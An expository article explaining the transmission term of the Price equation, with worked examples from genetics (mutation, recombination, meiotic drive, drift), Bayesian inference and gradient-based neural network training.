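# What the transmission term of the Price equation represents in evolution, Bayesian inference and gradient learning

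## The Price equation and its two terms

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology for the change in an average. It applies to any population whose members each have a numerical value, such as a height or a probability. The average can change because members' shares of the population change, or because their values change. The selection term measures the first effect and the transmission term measures the second, and they add up to exactly the total change.

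George Price derived the equation for the frequency of a gene in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), after leaving an engineering job at IBM at 44 to study evolutionary genetics in London. His second paper, in 1972, extended the mathematics to every kind of selection, both within biology and outside it.

The algebra of the Price equation is not limited to organisms. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats natural selection, Bayesian inference and the training of neural networks as cases of the same equation. Much of the difference between the three is in what the transmission term contains. In genetics it contains mutation and other differences between parents and offspring. In the simplest kind of Bayesian inference it is zero, and in the training of neural networks its contents depend a good deal on how one sets up the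 calculation.

### Units, values and fitness

Each member of the population is a unit, labeled i. Unit i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, and the shares sum to 1. It also has a value zᵢ, the number whose average we want to track. The average is z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ, where Σ means a sum over all units.

Each member of the new population one step later traces back to a unit in the old one. Biologists call these units parents and offspring, though the link need not be birth. Here q′ᵢ is the share of the new population that descends from unit i, and z′ᵢ is the average value among those descendants. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that q′ᵢ is the share that comes from unit i, which may differ from the share that resembles unit i. If i stands for the red flowers in a field, q′ᵢ is the share of the new population that descends from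 red flowers, whatever colour those descendants are.

Relative fitness, wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ, is the factor by which a unit's share grows or shrinks. A unit with w = 2 doubles its share, and one with w = 0 leaves no descendants. Since Σ qᵢwᵢ = Σ q′ᵢ = 1, the average of w is always 1. Many statements of the equation instead use raw offspring counts and include average fitness as an extra factor. Fitness in this sense describes what actually happened, including the effects of luck. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows how to average it over the possible outcomes to remove those effects.

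In genetics the unit is usually an organism, and its fitness is its relative contribution to the next generation. Its value may be a measured trait, such as height, or a gene frequency. Genes come in variants called alleles, and a person carries two copies of most genes, so the frequency of a given allele within one person is 0, ½ or 1. The average across people is the allele's frequency in the population. Offspring can differ from their parents through mutation, which changes one allele into another, and through recombination, which shuffles genetic material into new combinations when eggs and sperm form. They can also differ for non-genetic reasons. *The Fundamental Equations of Change in Statistical Ensembles and Biological Populations* (Frank and Bruggeman, 2020) describes an improving environment that raises the measured trait in every individual. This rise doesn't favour any unit over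 another, so it belongs to the transmission term.

### The derivation

Write the descendants' value as z′ᵢ = zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δ means "change in". The change in the average is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Now replace q′ᵢ by qᵢwᵢ and z′ᵢ by zᵢ + Δzᵢ:

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Collect the parts that contain zᵢ and the part that contains Δzᵢ:

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

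The second sum is the average of wΔz over the old population, written E(wΔz). The first sum is a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. By definition Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z), and because E(w) = 1 this is Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ, the same as the first sum. So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

These steps use the definition of an average and the fact that shares sum to 1. They assume nothing about heredity or causes. The result is an identity, so it holds for any two populations that can be linked in this way. Biologists still argue over whether an identity can explain anything.

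Fitness appears in the second term because the Price equation weights changes in value by the new shares, so a shift in a unit with many descendants counts for more than the same shift in a unit with few. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the equation as the product rule of calculus for steps of finite size, in which the change in qz is (Δq)z + q′Δz. When shares and values both change, one of the two changes has to be measured against the new state of the other.

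The selection term is positive when units with high values tend to have high fitness. It equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against value, multiplied by the variance of the values, so it is zero if all units have the same value. According to Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, Robertson in 1966 and Li in 1967 had each found this covariance independently. Price added the transmission term, which made the equation exact.

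### A worked example

Take two units of equal weight. The fitter one starts with the higher value, but its offspring fall short of it.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Share before, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value before, z | 1 | 3 |
| Relative fitness, w | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Change in value, Δz | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Share after, q′ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Value after, z′ | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The average starts at 2. For the selection term, E(wz) = 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (1.5 × 3) = 2.5, and subtracting the old average leaves +0.5. The transmission term is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (1.5 × −0.4) = 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25. The average should therefore rise by 0.25 to 2.25, which matches the new average calculated directly, 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 2.6 = 2.25. Selection alone would have raised the average to 2.5, but changes in the offspring removed half of that gain.

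The transmission term itself has two parts. Apply the definition of covariance to w and Δz, again with E(w) = 1, and it becomes

E(wΔz) = E(Δz) + Cov(w, Δz)

The first part is the plain average change, with every unit counted at its old share. Here it is (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.1. The second part records whether the fitter units changed differently from the others. Unit B had both the higher fitness and the fall in value, so Cov(w, Δz) is negative, and it comes to −0.15. More than half of the transmission term thus exists only because change and fitness went together. (The version of the equation in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz), counts this −0.15 under selection.)

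When some units leave no descendants, the split of the transmission term E(wΔz) into E(Δz) and Cov(w, Δz) depends on a convention about which Δz to assign them. Price (1970) mentions a college course as an example of selection outside genetics: if students with different IQs have different chances of passing, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish. Suppose that half of the students drop out and that each of the others gains 2 points. The finishers have w = 2 and the dropouts w = 0, so E(wΔz) = 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, whatever the dropouts' Δz. But E(Δz) includes the dropouts. If their change is set to zero, as Price did for parents without offspring, E(Δz) and Cov(w, Δz) are both 1. If it is set to 2, on the assumption that they too would have gained 2 points had they stayed, E(Δz) is 2 and Cov(w, Δz) is 0.

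### Empty terms and terms that cancel

If no student's IQ changes during the course, every Δz is zero, so the transmission term is zero too.

A term can also be zero because its parts cancel. In the two-unit example, if the offspring of A shift by +0.6 and those of B by −0.2, the transmission term is 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0. The average moves to 2.5, just as it would if the offspring had kept their parents' values. The total doesn't show that the values in the population have changed from 1 and 3 to 1.6 and 2.8.

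The split shows the changes in this case, since E(Δz) is +0.2 and Cov(w, Δz) is −0.2, but it can miss changes in other cases. For example, three units of equal weight could have fitness 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their values could shift by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. The plain average change and its covariance with fitness would both be zero, even though all three units had changed.

Changes can also cancel within a single unit, because z′ᵢ is an average over all the offspring of one parent. If a parent has a trait value of 1 and its two offspring have values of 0.8 and 1.2, then Δz = 0 although neither offspring matches the parent. One therefore has to look at the individual offspring before calling the term empty.

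Price argued that the transmission term can be dropped if the formation of eggs and sperm and their union in fertilization are random with respect to a gene, because the term is then zero apart from sampling effects, which tend to average out. For example, a parent with one copy of an allele will, by chance, pass it to more than half of one brood and less than half of another. These deviations tend to cancel in the average, even though the individual broods differ from their parents.

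### Bayesian inference and gradient training

Bayesian inference is a rule for revising probabilities in the light of data. It starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, called the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the revised probabilities, called the posterior. In terms of the Price equation, the hypotheses are the units and their prior probabilities are the shares. The value can be any number attached to a hypothesis, most naturally the parameter it asserts. Relative fitness is the likelihood divided by its average under the prior. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, writes the posterior as the prior times this normalized likelihood, which matches q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ. For example, a coin might land heads either 25% or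 75% of the time, with both hypotheses starting at probability ½. If one toss comes up heads, the likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.75, their average is 0.5, and the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, the same as for the two units above. The posterior is 0.25 and 0.75, and the expected chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The selection term, Cov(w, z) = 0.125, accounts for the whole increase.

Gradient training is the usual way to fit a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameter vector θ. A loss measures how badly the network's predictions match the data, so performance U can be defined as the negative of the loss. The gradient ∇U lists the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. Each update changes the parameters by Δθ = η∇U, where η is the learning rate, or step size. For example, with a single parameter at θ = 2, a loss of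 (θ − 5)² and η = 0.1, the slope of performance is 6, so the parameter moves to 2.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. In the Price equation, the unit is then a parameter vector and the value is θ itself, which can be treated one parameter at a time.

Fitness is harder to identify in a single training run because the run is a population of one. Its share is 1 before and after each step, so its relative fitness is 1 whatever happens to the loss. Fitness can vary only if there are several parameter vectors with weights that change. Each vector's weight might then grow in proportion to its performance, but this requires a positive score. If two vectors have losses of 9 and 1, using negative loss as the score and dividing by the average of −5 gives the worse vector a fitness of 1.8 and the better one 0.2. A score such as e raised to the power of minus the loss gives the better vector the higher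 fitness. Frank starts from a weighted population of this kind and narrows it to a single vector to derive the force-metric-bias law, which divides each learning step into a scaled gradient, a bias and a noise term.

### What to settle before computing anything

Both terms depend on what counts as a unit, which value it carries, how long a step lasts and which offspring belongs to which parent. The equation holds for any of these choices, so it cannot be used to detect an awkward one.

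The choice of units determines what the selection term includes. In one of Frank's examples, the units are groups of organisms and the value is the frequency of a type within each group. The selection term then covers competition between groups. Competition between individuals within a group changes the type's frequency in that group, so it goes into the transmission term, even though a biologist would call it selection.

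For the same organisms, the transmission term can be nonzero when the value is size and zero when the value is an allele that affects size. Bacteria reproduce by copying all their DNA and dividing. If they are moved to a richer medium, every descendant may grow larger than its parent, but without mutation each one still carries its parent's allele. Frank noted in 2012 that people applying the equation often look for a value that stays the same from parent to offspring, because the transmission term is then close to zero and the covariance term accounts for nearly all of the change. The value can also be a squared distance from the mean, in which case the equation tracks changes in the population's spread that its average may not reveal.

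The length of the step affects the two parts of the transmission term differently. If every change in the worked example is halved, the fitnesses become 0.75 and 1.25 and the shifts +0.1 and −0.2. The plain average change then halves, from −0.1 to −0.05, but the covariance part falls to a quarter, from −0.15 to −0.0375, because it multiplies one change by another. In very short steps the covariance part is close to zero. The result also depends on when the offspring are counted. Price counted them at conception and warned that a later count can include selection among the offspring themselves, in which case the covariance alone no longer suffices. The equation cannot simply be run forward, because it gives a new average but not the new covariance needed for the next step.

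The remaining step is to pair offspring with parents. A child has two parents, so one can either assign half of the child to each or count each successful egg or sperm as an offspring with one parent. In culture, the link may be influence. For example, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* compares the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of songs in an earlier and a later set of people, and pairs each person in the later set with those who influenced them.

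The pairing of descendants with ancestors can determine whether a mutation's effect appears in the selection term or the transmission term. Suppose half of a population has value 0 and half has value 1, every unit leaves one offspring, and a tenth of the offspring of the 0s mutate to 1. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If each offspring is paired with its actual parent, every fitness is 1, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 0.05. But Frank also allows a mapping in which changed individuals count as descendants of the type they have become. The 0s then have a fitness of 0.9 and the 1s a fitness of 1.1, and no unit changes its value, so the selection term is 0.05 and the transmission term is zero.

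## Computing the term in genetics: mutation, recombination and unfair inheritance

If we pair every offspring with its actual parent, the transmission term includes anything that makes offspring differ genetically from their parents. This can be mutation, recombination or unfair inheritance, in which a parent passes on one of its two alleles more often than the other. These processes don't all change the same averages, and recombination doesn't change the frequency of an allele, which is the most commonly tracked value.

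### Mutation

Haploid organisms carry one copy of each gene. Suppose a haploid population starts with 100 individuals of type A and 100 of type B. Each A leaves two offspring and each B leaves one, but a tenth of the As' offspring mutate to B. The As leave 180 As and 20 Bs, and the Bs leave 100 Bs. The frequency of A rises from 0.5 to 180/300, or 0.6.

To divide this rise between the two terms, give every A the value 1 and every B the value 0, so that the average value is the frequency of A. The average number of offspring is 1.5, so relative fitness is 2/1.5 = 1.333 for A and 0.667 for B. The selection term is 0.5 × 1.333 × 1 − 0.5 = +0.167. The offspring of an A have an average value of 0.9, so Δz is −0.1 for A and 0 for B. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.333 × (−0.1) = −0.067, and the two terms add up to the rise of 0.1.

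The unweighted average change, E(Δz), is −0.05. The other −0.017 is Cov(w, Δz), which is nonzero because the only type that can mutate also has more offspring. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, expect mutation to be typically uncorrelated with fitness, which is reasonable for mutations scattered over a whole genome but doesn't hold in this example.

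The value can also be fitness itself, measured here as the number of offspring, 2 for A and 1 for B, because the average of relative fitness is always 1. Average fitness starts at 1.5, and the selection term is 0.5 × 1.333 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.667 × 1 − 1.5 = +0.167. Nine tenths of A's offspring will have two offspring and one tenth will have one, an average of 1.9, so the transmission term is again −0.067 and average fitness rises to 1.6. These numbers match the earlier ones only because A leaves exactly one more offspring than B. When the value is fitness, the selection term equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, here 0.25/1.5. It can never be negative, so any fall in average fitness must come from the transmission term.

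Repeating the calculation at other frequencies of A gives the following.

| Frequency of A | Selection term | Transmission term | Next frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.167 | −0.067 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | +0.150 | −0.075 | 0.675 |
| 0.8 | +0.089 | −0.089 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | +0.047 | −0.095 | 0.853 |

As A spreads beyond one half, the population becomes less varied, which weakens selection, and it contains more As that can mutate. At a frequency of 0.8 the two terms cancel. Biologists call this mutation-selection balance. A tenth of A's offspring still mutate in every generation, but A's frequency stays constant because selection removes Bs as fast as mutation supplies them.

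At this balance average fitness is 1.8, whereas a population of As that never mutated would have a fitness of 2. The shortfall, as a fraction of the best type's fitness, is the mutation load. Here it is 0.1, the same as the mutation rate, and making the mutation less harmful wouldn't reduce it. For A to keep its frequency, average fitness has to equal the number of unmutated offspring per A, which is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 regardless of B's fitness. If each B left 1.5 offspring instead of 1, A's frequency at the balance would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. There would be more Bs, each doing less harm, and average fitness would still be 1.8. This result assumes that B never mutates back to A. It also fails if each B leaves more than 1.8 offspring, because the average would then always exceed 1.8 and A would die out.

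Mutation-accumulation experiments come close to measuring the transmission term by itself. The experimenter splits a population into many very small lines and picks the parents of each generation at random, so most mutations barely affect who reproduces, and the selection term is near zero on average over the lines. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, started 55 lines of inbred mice, mated brothers with sisters for 21 generations, and compared the mice with controls bred from frozen embryos of the original stock. Mutation had reduced body weight and tail length by 0.04% to 0.3% per generation. Litter size and the number of surviving young had fallen by about 0.2% per generation, but the confidence intervals for these two included zero. Tails became 5.0% shorter over the experiment but were only 1.1% shorter than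 the controls' tails at the end, so most of the change was probably environmental.

Chebib and colleagues review earlier experiments on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in which selection cancelled this decline. Lines kept almost free of selection lost around 0.1% of their fitness per generation, but populations of just ten worms lost essentially none. Most of the damage evidently came from mutations harmful enough for selection to remove even in a population that small.

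### Mutation bias

The mice also show a mutation bias, meaning new mutations change a trait more in one direction than the other. In these experiments the bias is the plain average change, E(Δz). In *Why are we all not ten feet tall (or point masses)?*, Baer and Teotónio (2026) write it as Uα, the number of new mutations per genome per generation times their average effect. Experiments on many organisms have found a bias toward smaller bodies.

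The size of the bias can depend on the organism in which the mutations occur. Baer and Teotónio discuss an experiment by King and McGuigan on wing size in the fruit fly *Drosophila serrata*. King and McGuigan split each of five inbred strains, whose wing sizes spanned a range of about 10%, into roughly 64 lines and measured every line in each of 32 generations. They excluded one strain from the analysis because its fitness was very low. Of the other four, the smallest strain and the two largest evolved smaller wings, and the bias was stronger in the two large strains. The remaining strain, close to the middle of the range, didn't change. Its lines didn't diverge from one another either, which suggests that mutations in that strain had no effect on wing size. If some mutations had enlarged the wings and others had shrunk them, the average could have stayed the same, but the lines would have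 diverged.

King and McGuigan propose that an intermediate wing size is best. If so, in a population of small flies the selection term would be positive and the transmission term negative, so the two could balance. In a population of large flies both terms would be negative, and wings would shrink faster than under either process alone.

### Recombination

Some haploid organisms, such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, mate in pairs. In this example, one gene has the alleles A and a, and another has B and b (these letters no longer stand for the two types above). An individual's combination of alleles is its haplotype. At the start, half of the population is AB and half is ab. All individuals are equally fit and mate at random. Recombination is free, so an offspring is equally likely to inherit its two alleles from the same parent or from different parents.

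The convenient unit is a mated pair, which Rice (2008) mentions in *A stochastic version of the Price equation* as one way to handle sexual reproduction. A quarter of the pairs are AB with AB, a quarter are ab with ab, and half are mixed, AB with ab. The unmixed pairs have offspring just like themselves. A mixed pair produces AB, Ab, aB and ab in equal numbers, so the frequency of AB is 0.5 within the pair and 0.25 among its offspring. With every relative fitness equal to 1, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125, so the frequency of AB falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

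Allele A, by contrast, makes up half of the alleles at its gene in a mixed pair, and half of the pair's offspring have it, so its frequency doesn't change in any pair. The average of an additive trait, in which each allele contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, doesn't change either. Suppose that A and B each add 1 unit to an individual's size. The two members of a mixed pair have sizes of 2 and 0, their offspring have sizes of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and both averages are 1. But if the alleles interact, so that having A and B together adds 2 more units, an AB individual has a size of 4, and the average across the population falls.

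| Value tracked | Average before | Average after | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of haplotype AB | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Frequency of allele A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Size, additive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Size, with 2 extra units for A and B together | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Recombination is the same in all four rows, but whether it is visible depends on the choice of value. The fall in the last row equals the extra 2 units times the fall in the frequency of AB, so only the part of the trait that depends on the interaction changes.

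In the paper that introduced the equation, Price wrote that his covariance formula holds for any number of genes and any kind of interaction among them. Recombination doesn't enter the formula because the values he had in mind were weighted sums of gene frequencies, such as his three-gene example, 2.3 + 1.2q_A − 0.7q_B + 0.5q_C. The genes may interact in any way in their effects on fitness, as long as the value itself is a sum of this kind. The frequency of a haplotype isn't such a sum, because it depends on which alleles occur together.

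Interactions matter most when the value is fitness. Suppose that AB and ab individuals both do well, while the mismatched Ab and aB types leave half as many offspring. If the population starts with only AB and ab, everyone is equally fit and the selection term is zero. After one round of mating, a quarter of the population is mismatched and average fitness has fallen by 12.5%, although no allele has changed in frequency. If the population had started with only Ab and aB, recombination would have raised average fitness by producing the matched types.

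Without selection, the frequency of AB falls to 0.3125 in the next generation and then approaches 0.25, the product of the frequencies of A and B. At 0.25, the transmission term for AB is zero even though recombination continues, because recombination in pairs of Ab and aB forms AB at the same rate as recombination in pairs of AB and ab breaks it up.

Animal breeders see a related effect in traits they measure directly. According to *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller, 2017), selected parents tend to have less extreme offspring, partly because their genes recombine with those of less extreme mates and partly because offspring generally don't inherit the effects of the environment. Suppose a breeder's chosen sheep grow 1 kg more wool than the flock average, but their offspring exceed the old average by only 0.4 kg. With wool weight as the value, the selection term is +1 kg and the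 transmission term is −0.6 kg. Breeders usually correct for this by tracking an animal's breeding value, the part of the trait it passes on to its offspring. The selection term is then +0.4 kg and the transmission term is close to zero, so the flock's total improvement is 0.4 kg either way.

A breeding value is a weighted sum of alleles, so recombination doesn't contribute to its transmission term. Grafen (2000), in *Developments of the Price equation and natural selection under uncertainty*, warns that the weights may change from one generation to the next. When genes interact, an allele's average effect depends on which other alleles it occurs with, and recombination changes these combinations. So even if the transmission term for this generation's breeding value is zero, that breeding value may not keep predicting the trait for many generations.

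### Unfair inheritance

Most animals are diploid, with two copies of each gene, and an individual with two different alleles normally passes each to half of its eggs or sperm. In meiotic drive, one allele gets into more than half of the successful eggs or sperm. A well-studied case is the t haplotype of the house mouse, a large block of linked genes on chromosome 17. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when fathers with one copy of t mated with females that had none, 89.7% of 175 offspring inherited t. In the reverse cross, 51.8% of 203 offspring inherited it, which is statistically indistinguishable from one half.

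For a father with one copy, the frequency of t is 0.5 in his body and 0.897 in his successful sperm, so Δz is +0.397. For a mother with one copy, Δz is about zero. Suppose that a fifth of the mice of each sex have one copy, none have two, and all are equally fit. The frequency of t is then 0.1. Half of all successful gametes (eggs and sperm) come from fathers, so the transmission term is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.397 = +0.04. In one generation t would go from 10% to 14% without any benefit to the mice that carry it.

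Selection prevents t from taking over, partly because embryos with two copies die or grow up sterile, depending on the variant. Other factors must also limit t. If the death of these embryos were the only disadvantage, t would stabilize with about two thirds of adults carrying it, given drive of 89.7% in males. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, between zero and about 30% carry it in real populations. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* describes a wild population in which t became rarer, and notes that most known drive systems harm the individuals that carry them. Such harm makes Cov(w, Δz) negative, since the parents with a positive Δz have fewer offspring.

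The mouse crosses also show why Price wanted offspring counted at conception. When both parents had one copy of t, 78.6% of 109 pups carried it, and each carrier had a single copy because the embryos with two had died. The frequency of t was therefore 0.39 among the pups, against 0.5 in their parents. Counting at birth would make the transmission term negative even though drive favoured t. Including the dead embryos implies that the fathers passed on t about 73% of the time and that its frequency at conception was about 0.61. Drive was weaker here than in the first cross, so a father's Δz can depend on his mate as well as his own genes.

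A male mouse with one copy of the t haplotype makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but products of the haplotype damage the tails of the sperm that lack it. The unfair inheritance comes from this competition among one male's sperm, not from the division of the chromosomes. It belongs in the transmission term only because the units are mice. If the units were individual sperm, the same process would go into the selection term.

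Nobody knows how often drive contributes to the transmission term in nature. *A method to screen for meiotic drive using embryonic markers* points out that known drivers are uncommon, but researchers found most of them by accident, usually because the driver was strong and linked to a sex chromosome or a visible trait. Weak drivers elsewhere in the genome could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Where chance goes

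Genetic drift is change in gene frequencies through chance. Chance affects how many offspring each parent leaves and how many of those offspring inherit a given allele. In the Price equation, the first effect enters the covariance term and the second enters the transmission term.

In a hypothetical population of four diploid parents, AA, Aa, Aa and aa, the frequency of A is 0.5 and the alleles have no effect on survival or reproduction. The next generation comes from eight successful gametes. By chance, AA supplies three, each Aa supplies two and aa supplies one. The relative fitnesses are therefore 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the selection term is (1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0)/4 − 0.5 = +0.125. Also by chance, the first Aa parent passes on A both times, while the second passes on A once and a once. Δz is +0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, so the transmission term is 0.5/4 = +0.125.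 Six of the eight gametes carry A, so its frequency has drifted from 0.5 to 0.75.

Price's 1970 text supports placing drift in both terms, although he does so explicitly only for the second, where he calls the sampling effects "random drift". He defines fitness as the number of successful gametes that an individual actually produced. If a falling tree kills one of two identical twins before it breeds, their fitnesses differ, and the accident enters the covariance, which is the first term. Later authors often mention drift in only one of the terms. Grafen calls the second term drive when the departure from fair inheritance is systematic and drift when it is only sampling error, while Queller notes that the first term technically includes drift as well.

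In the standard textbook model of drift, each gamete comes from a randomly chosen parent and carries one of that parent's two alleles at random. If a quarter of the parents are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, the choice of parent contributes a variance of 0.125 per gamete, and the choice of allele within Aa parents contributes another 0.125. On average, drift is therefore split evenly between the selection and transmission terms. The split can differ in other populations. Asexual organisms don't shuffle alleles this way, so all their drift is in the selection term, apart from luck in which offspring mutate. If every diploid parent left exactly two gametes, all the drift would be in the transmission term.

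One can also take the individual allele copy as the unit, as Queller does when deriving the change in an allele's frequency. A copy of A leaves only copies of A unless it mutates, so if the parent passes on its other allele instead, the copy counts as having failed to reproduce. The selection term then includes both kinds of luck and meiotic drive, and mutation is the only process discussed here that remains in the transmission term.

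Grafen removes luck from the equation by averaging over all possible outcomes. He separates the outcome of meiosis (the cell division that makes eggs and sperm) from all other uncertain events, and assumes that meiosis is fair and that there is no selection among gametes. Each parent's Δz then averages to zero whatever else happens, and so does the transmission term, which leaves only the covariance between a parent's value and its expected relative fitness. Grafen's value is a weighted sum of alleles, so recombination doesn't change this result, but mutation would.

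Luck still affects the selection term after averaging. In one of Rice's examples, individuals of type 0 leave either no offspring or one, and individuals of type 1 leave either one or two, with equal chances. In a very large population split evenly between the types, the frequency of type 1 rises by 6/24. With only one individual of each type, the frequency rises by 1/2, 1/2, 0 or 1/6 in four equally likely outcomes, an average of 7/24. Random variation in the number of offspring strengthens the expected effect of selection here because a given difference in offspring between the types changes the frequency more when the total number of offspring is small.

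Rice also identifies a case in which chance variation in offspring number changes the transmission term and does not average out. Suppose each parent in a large population has either one or three offspring with equal probability, and that an only offspring grows 1 cm taller than its parent while each of three grows 1 cm shorter. A parent's expected Δz is zero, but the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, so the expected transmission term is (0.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 1)/2 = −0.5 cm. The term is negative because most offspring come from the larger families, where offspring are shorter than their parents.

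## Why exact Bayesian updating leaves the term empty, and when it fills

Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of hypotheses but not the hypotheses themselves, so the transmission term is zero. The term becomes nonzero when the quantity being estimated changes over time. It can also be nonzero because of how a computer carries out the inference, or because the value assigned to each hypothesis depends on the probabilities.

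### A coin with three possible rates

Suppose a coin lands heads 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, and the three hypotheses start with equal probability. One toss comes up heads. The average likelihood is 0.5, so each hypothesis's relative fitness is its likelihood divided by 0.5.

| | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability, q | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Likelihood of heads | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
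| Relative fitness, w | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Posterior probability, q′ | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 |

The expected rate rises from 0.5 to 0.133 × 0.2 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.533 × 0.8 = 0.62. Fitness here is twice the rate, so its slope against the rate is 2, and the variance of the rates is 0.06. The selection term is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, which is the whole increase. The first hypothesis becomes less probable after the toss, but it still specifies a rate of 0.2.

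The prior enters this calculation only through the starting shares. (In gradient training a prior can instead take the form of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so changes the values.)

### The match with natural selection

Two authors independently described this match in 2009. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) compares Bayes' rule with the replicator equation, which multiplies each type's share of a population by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. In this comparison, the overall probability of the data corresponds to average fitness.

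Harper calls Bayesian inference a special case of the replicator equation because the equation also allows fitness to depend on the makeup of the population. For example, a rare colour may protect prey if predators search for the common one. But a hypothesis about a coin has the same likelihood however probable it was before the toss.

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, used the analogy to find theorems about how the posterior behaves when every hypothesis is wrong. He describes updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". The environment fluctuates because each new observation brings new likelihoods.

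Shalizi claims that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. The converse, that any system following the equation is doing Bayesian updating, is a separate claim. Iacovacci (2026) stresses this distinction in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* and adds that many systems have the same form without being cases of inference. For example, if savings accounts earn different interest rates, each account's share of the total follows the replicator equation, but its growth isn't evidence for any hypothesis. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), a game theory study, does use the equation directly for inference, treating it as the Bayesian update, and credits this view to Shalizi.

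### Hypotheses that start at zero

Shalizi writes a hypothesis's probability after many observations as its prior times the product of its relative fitnesses at each observation, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

Suppose the coin's true rate is 0.6, which isn't among the three hypotheses, and 100 tosses give 60 heads. The odds of 0.5 over 0.8 are then about 4,700 to 1, and 0.2 has almost no probability. The expected rate is 0.500 to three decimal places. Further tosses would tend to concentrate the posterior even more on this wrong rate. Shalizi proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those against which evidence builds up most slowly.

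A prior spread evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 gives an expected rate of 61/102, or 0.598, after the same tosses. This prior also gives 0.6 a probability of zero, as it does every exact rate, but it gives every small interval around 0.6 a positive probability, which updating can increase. The transmission term is still empty, because the rates near 0.6 were in the population from the start.

With an unlimited supply of hypotheses, selection can continue forever. Shalizi's example is a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of previous ones. They are all wrong, because each gives every pattern some probability, including a single 1 between two 0s, which never occurs. Chains with longer memories can approximate the sequence better, so probability keeps shifting toward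 them, and any given chain eventually loses its share. The predictions, averaged over all the chains, still converge on the correct ones.

### When the hidden quantity moves

Now suppose the coin wears with use, so that each toss moves its rate a tenth of the way toward 0.5. A rate of 0.2 becomes 0.23, 0.5 stays the same and 0.8 becomes 0.77. After the head, the transmission term is 0.133 × 0.03 − 0.533 × 0.03 = −0.012, and the expected rate at the next toss is 0.62 − 0.012 = 0.608.

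The plain average change, E(Δz), is zero because one rate rises as much as another falls. The −0.012 therefore comes entirely from Cov(w, Δz), which is negative because the head made the high rate more probable than the low one, and the high rate falls.

Inference about a moving quantity alternates between updating the probabilities when data arrive and moving the hypotheses to where the quantity should be at the next observation. The second step, prediction, has the same form as mutation.

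The movement can also be random. Suppose the coin doesn't wear, but after each toss there is a one-in-ten chance that someone secretly swaps it for a coin from a bag with equal numbers of the three types. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes with fixed probabilities and each observation depends on the current state. If the current coin has a rate of 0.2, the expected rate at the next toss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, the same as for the worn coin. The transmission term is therefore −0.012 again, even though the possible rates are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

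*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that a standard model of selection followed by mutation is identical to prediction in a hidden Markov model. Fitnesses serve as likelihoods, and mutation probabilities as the probabilities that the hidden state changes. Mutation can also give weight to a type that had none. If the prior had covered only 0.2 and 0.8, the swaps would have given 0.5 a probability of 1/30 after one step, whereas no number of tosses of an unchanging coin would have given it any.

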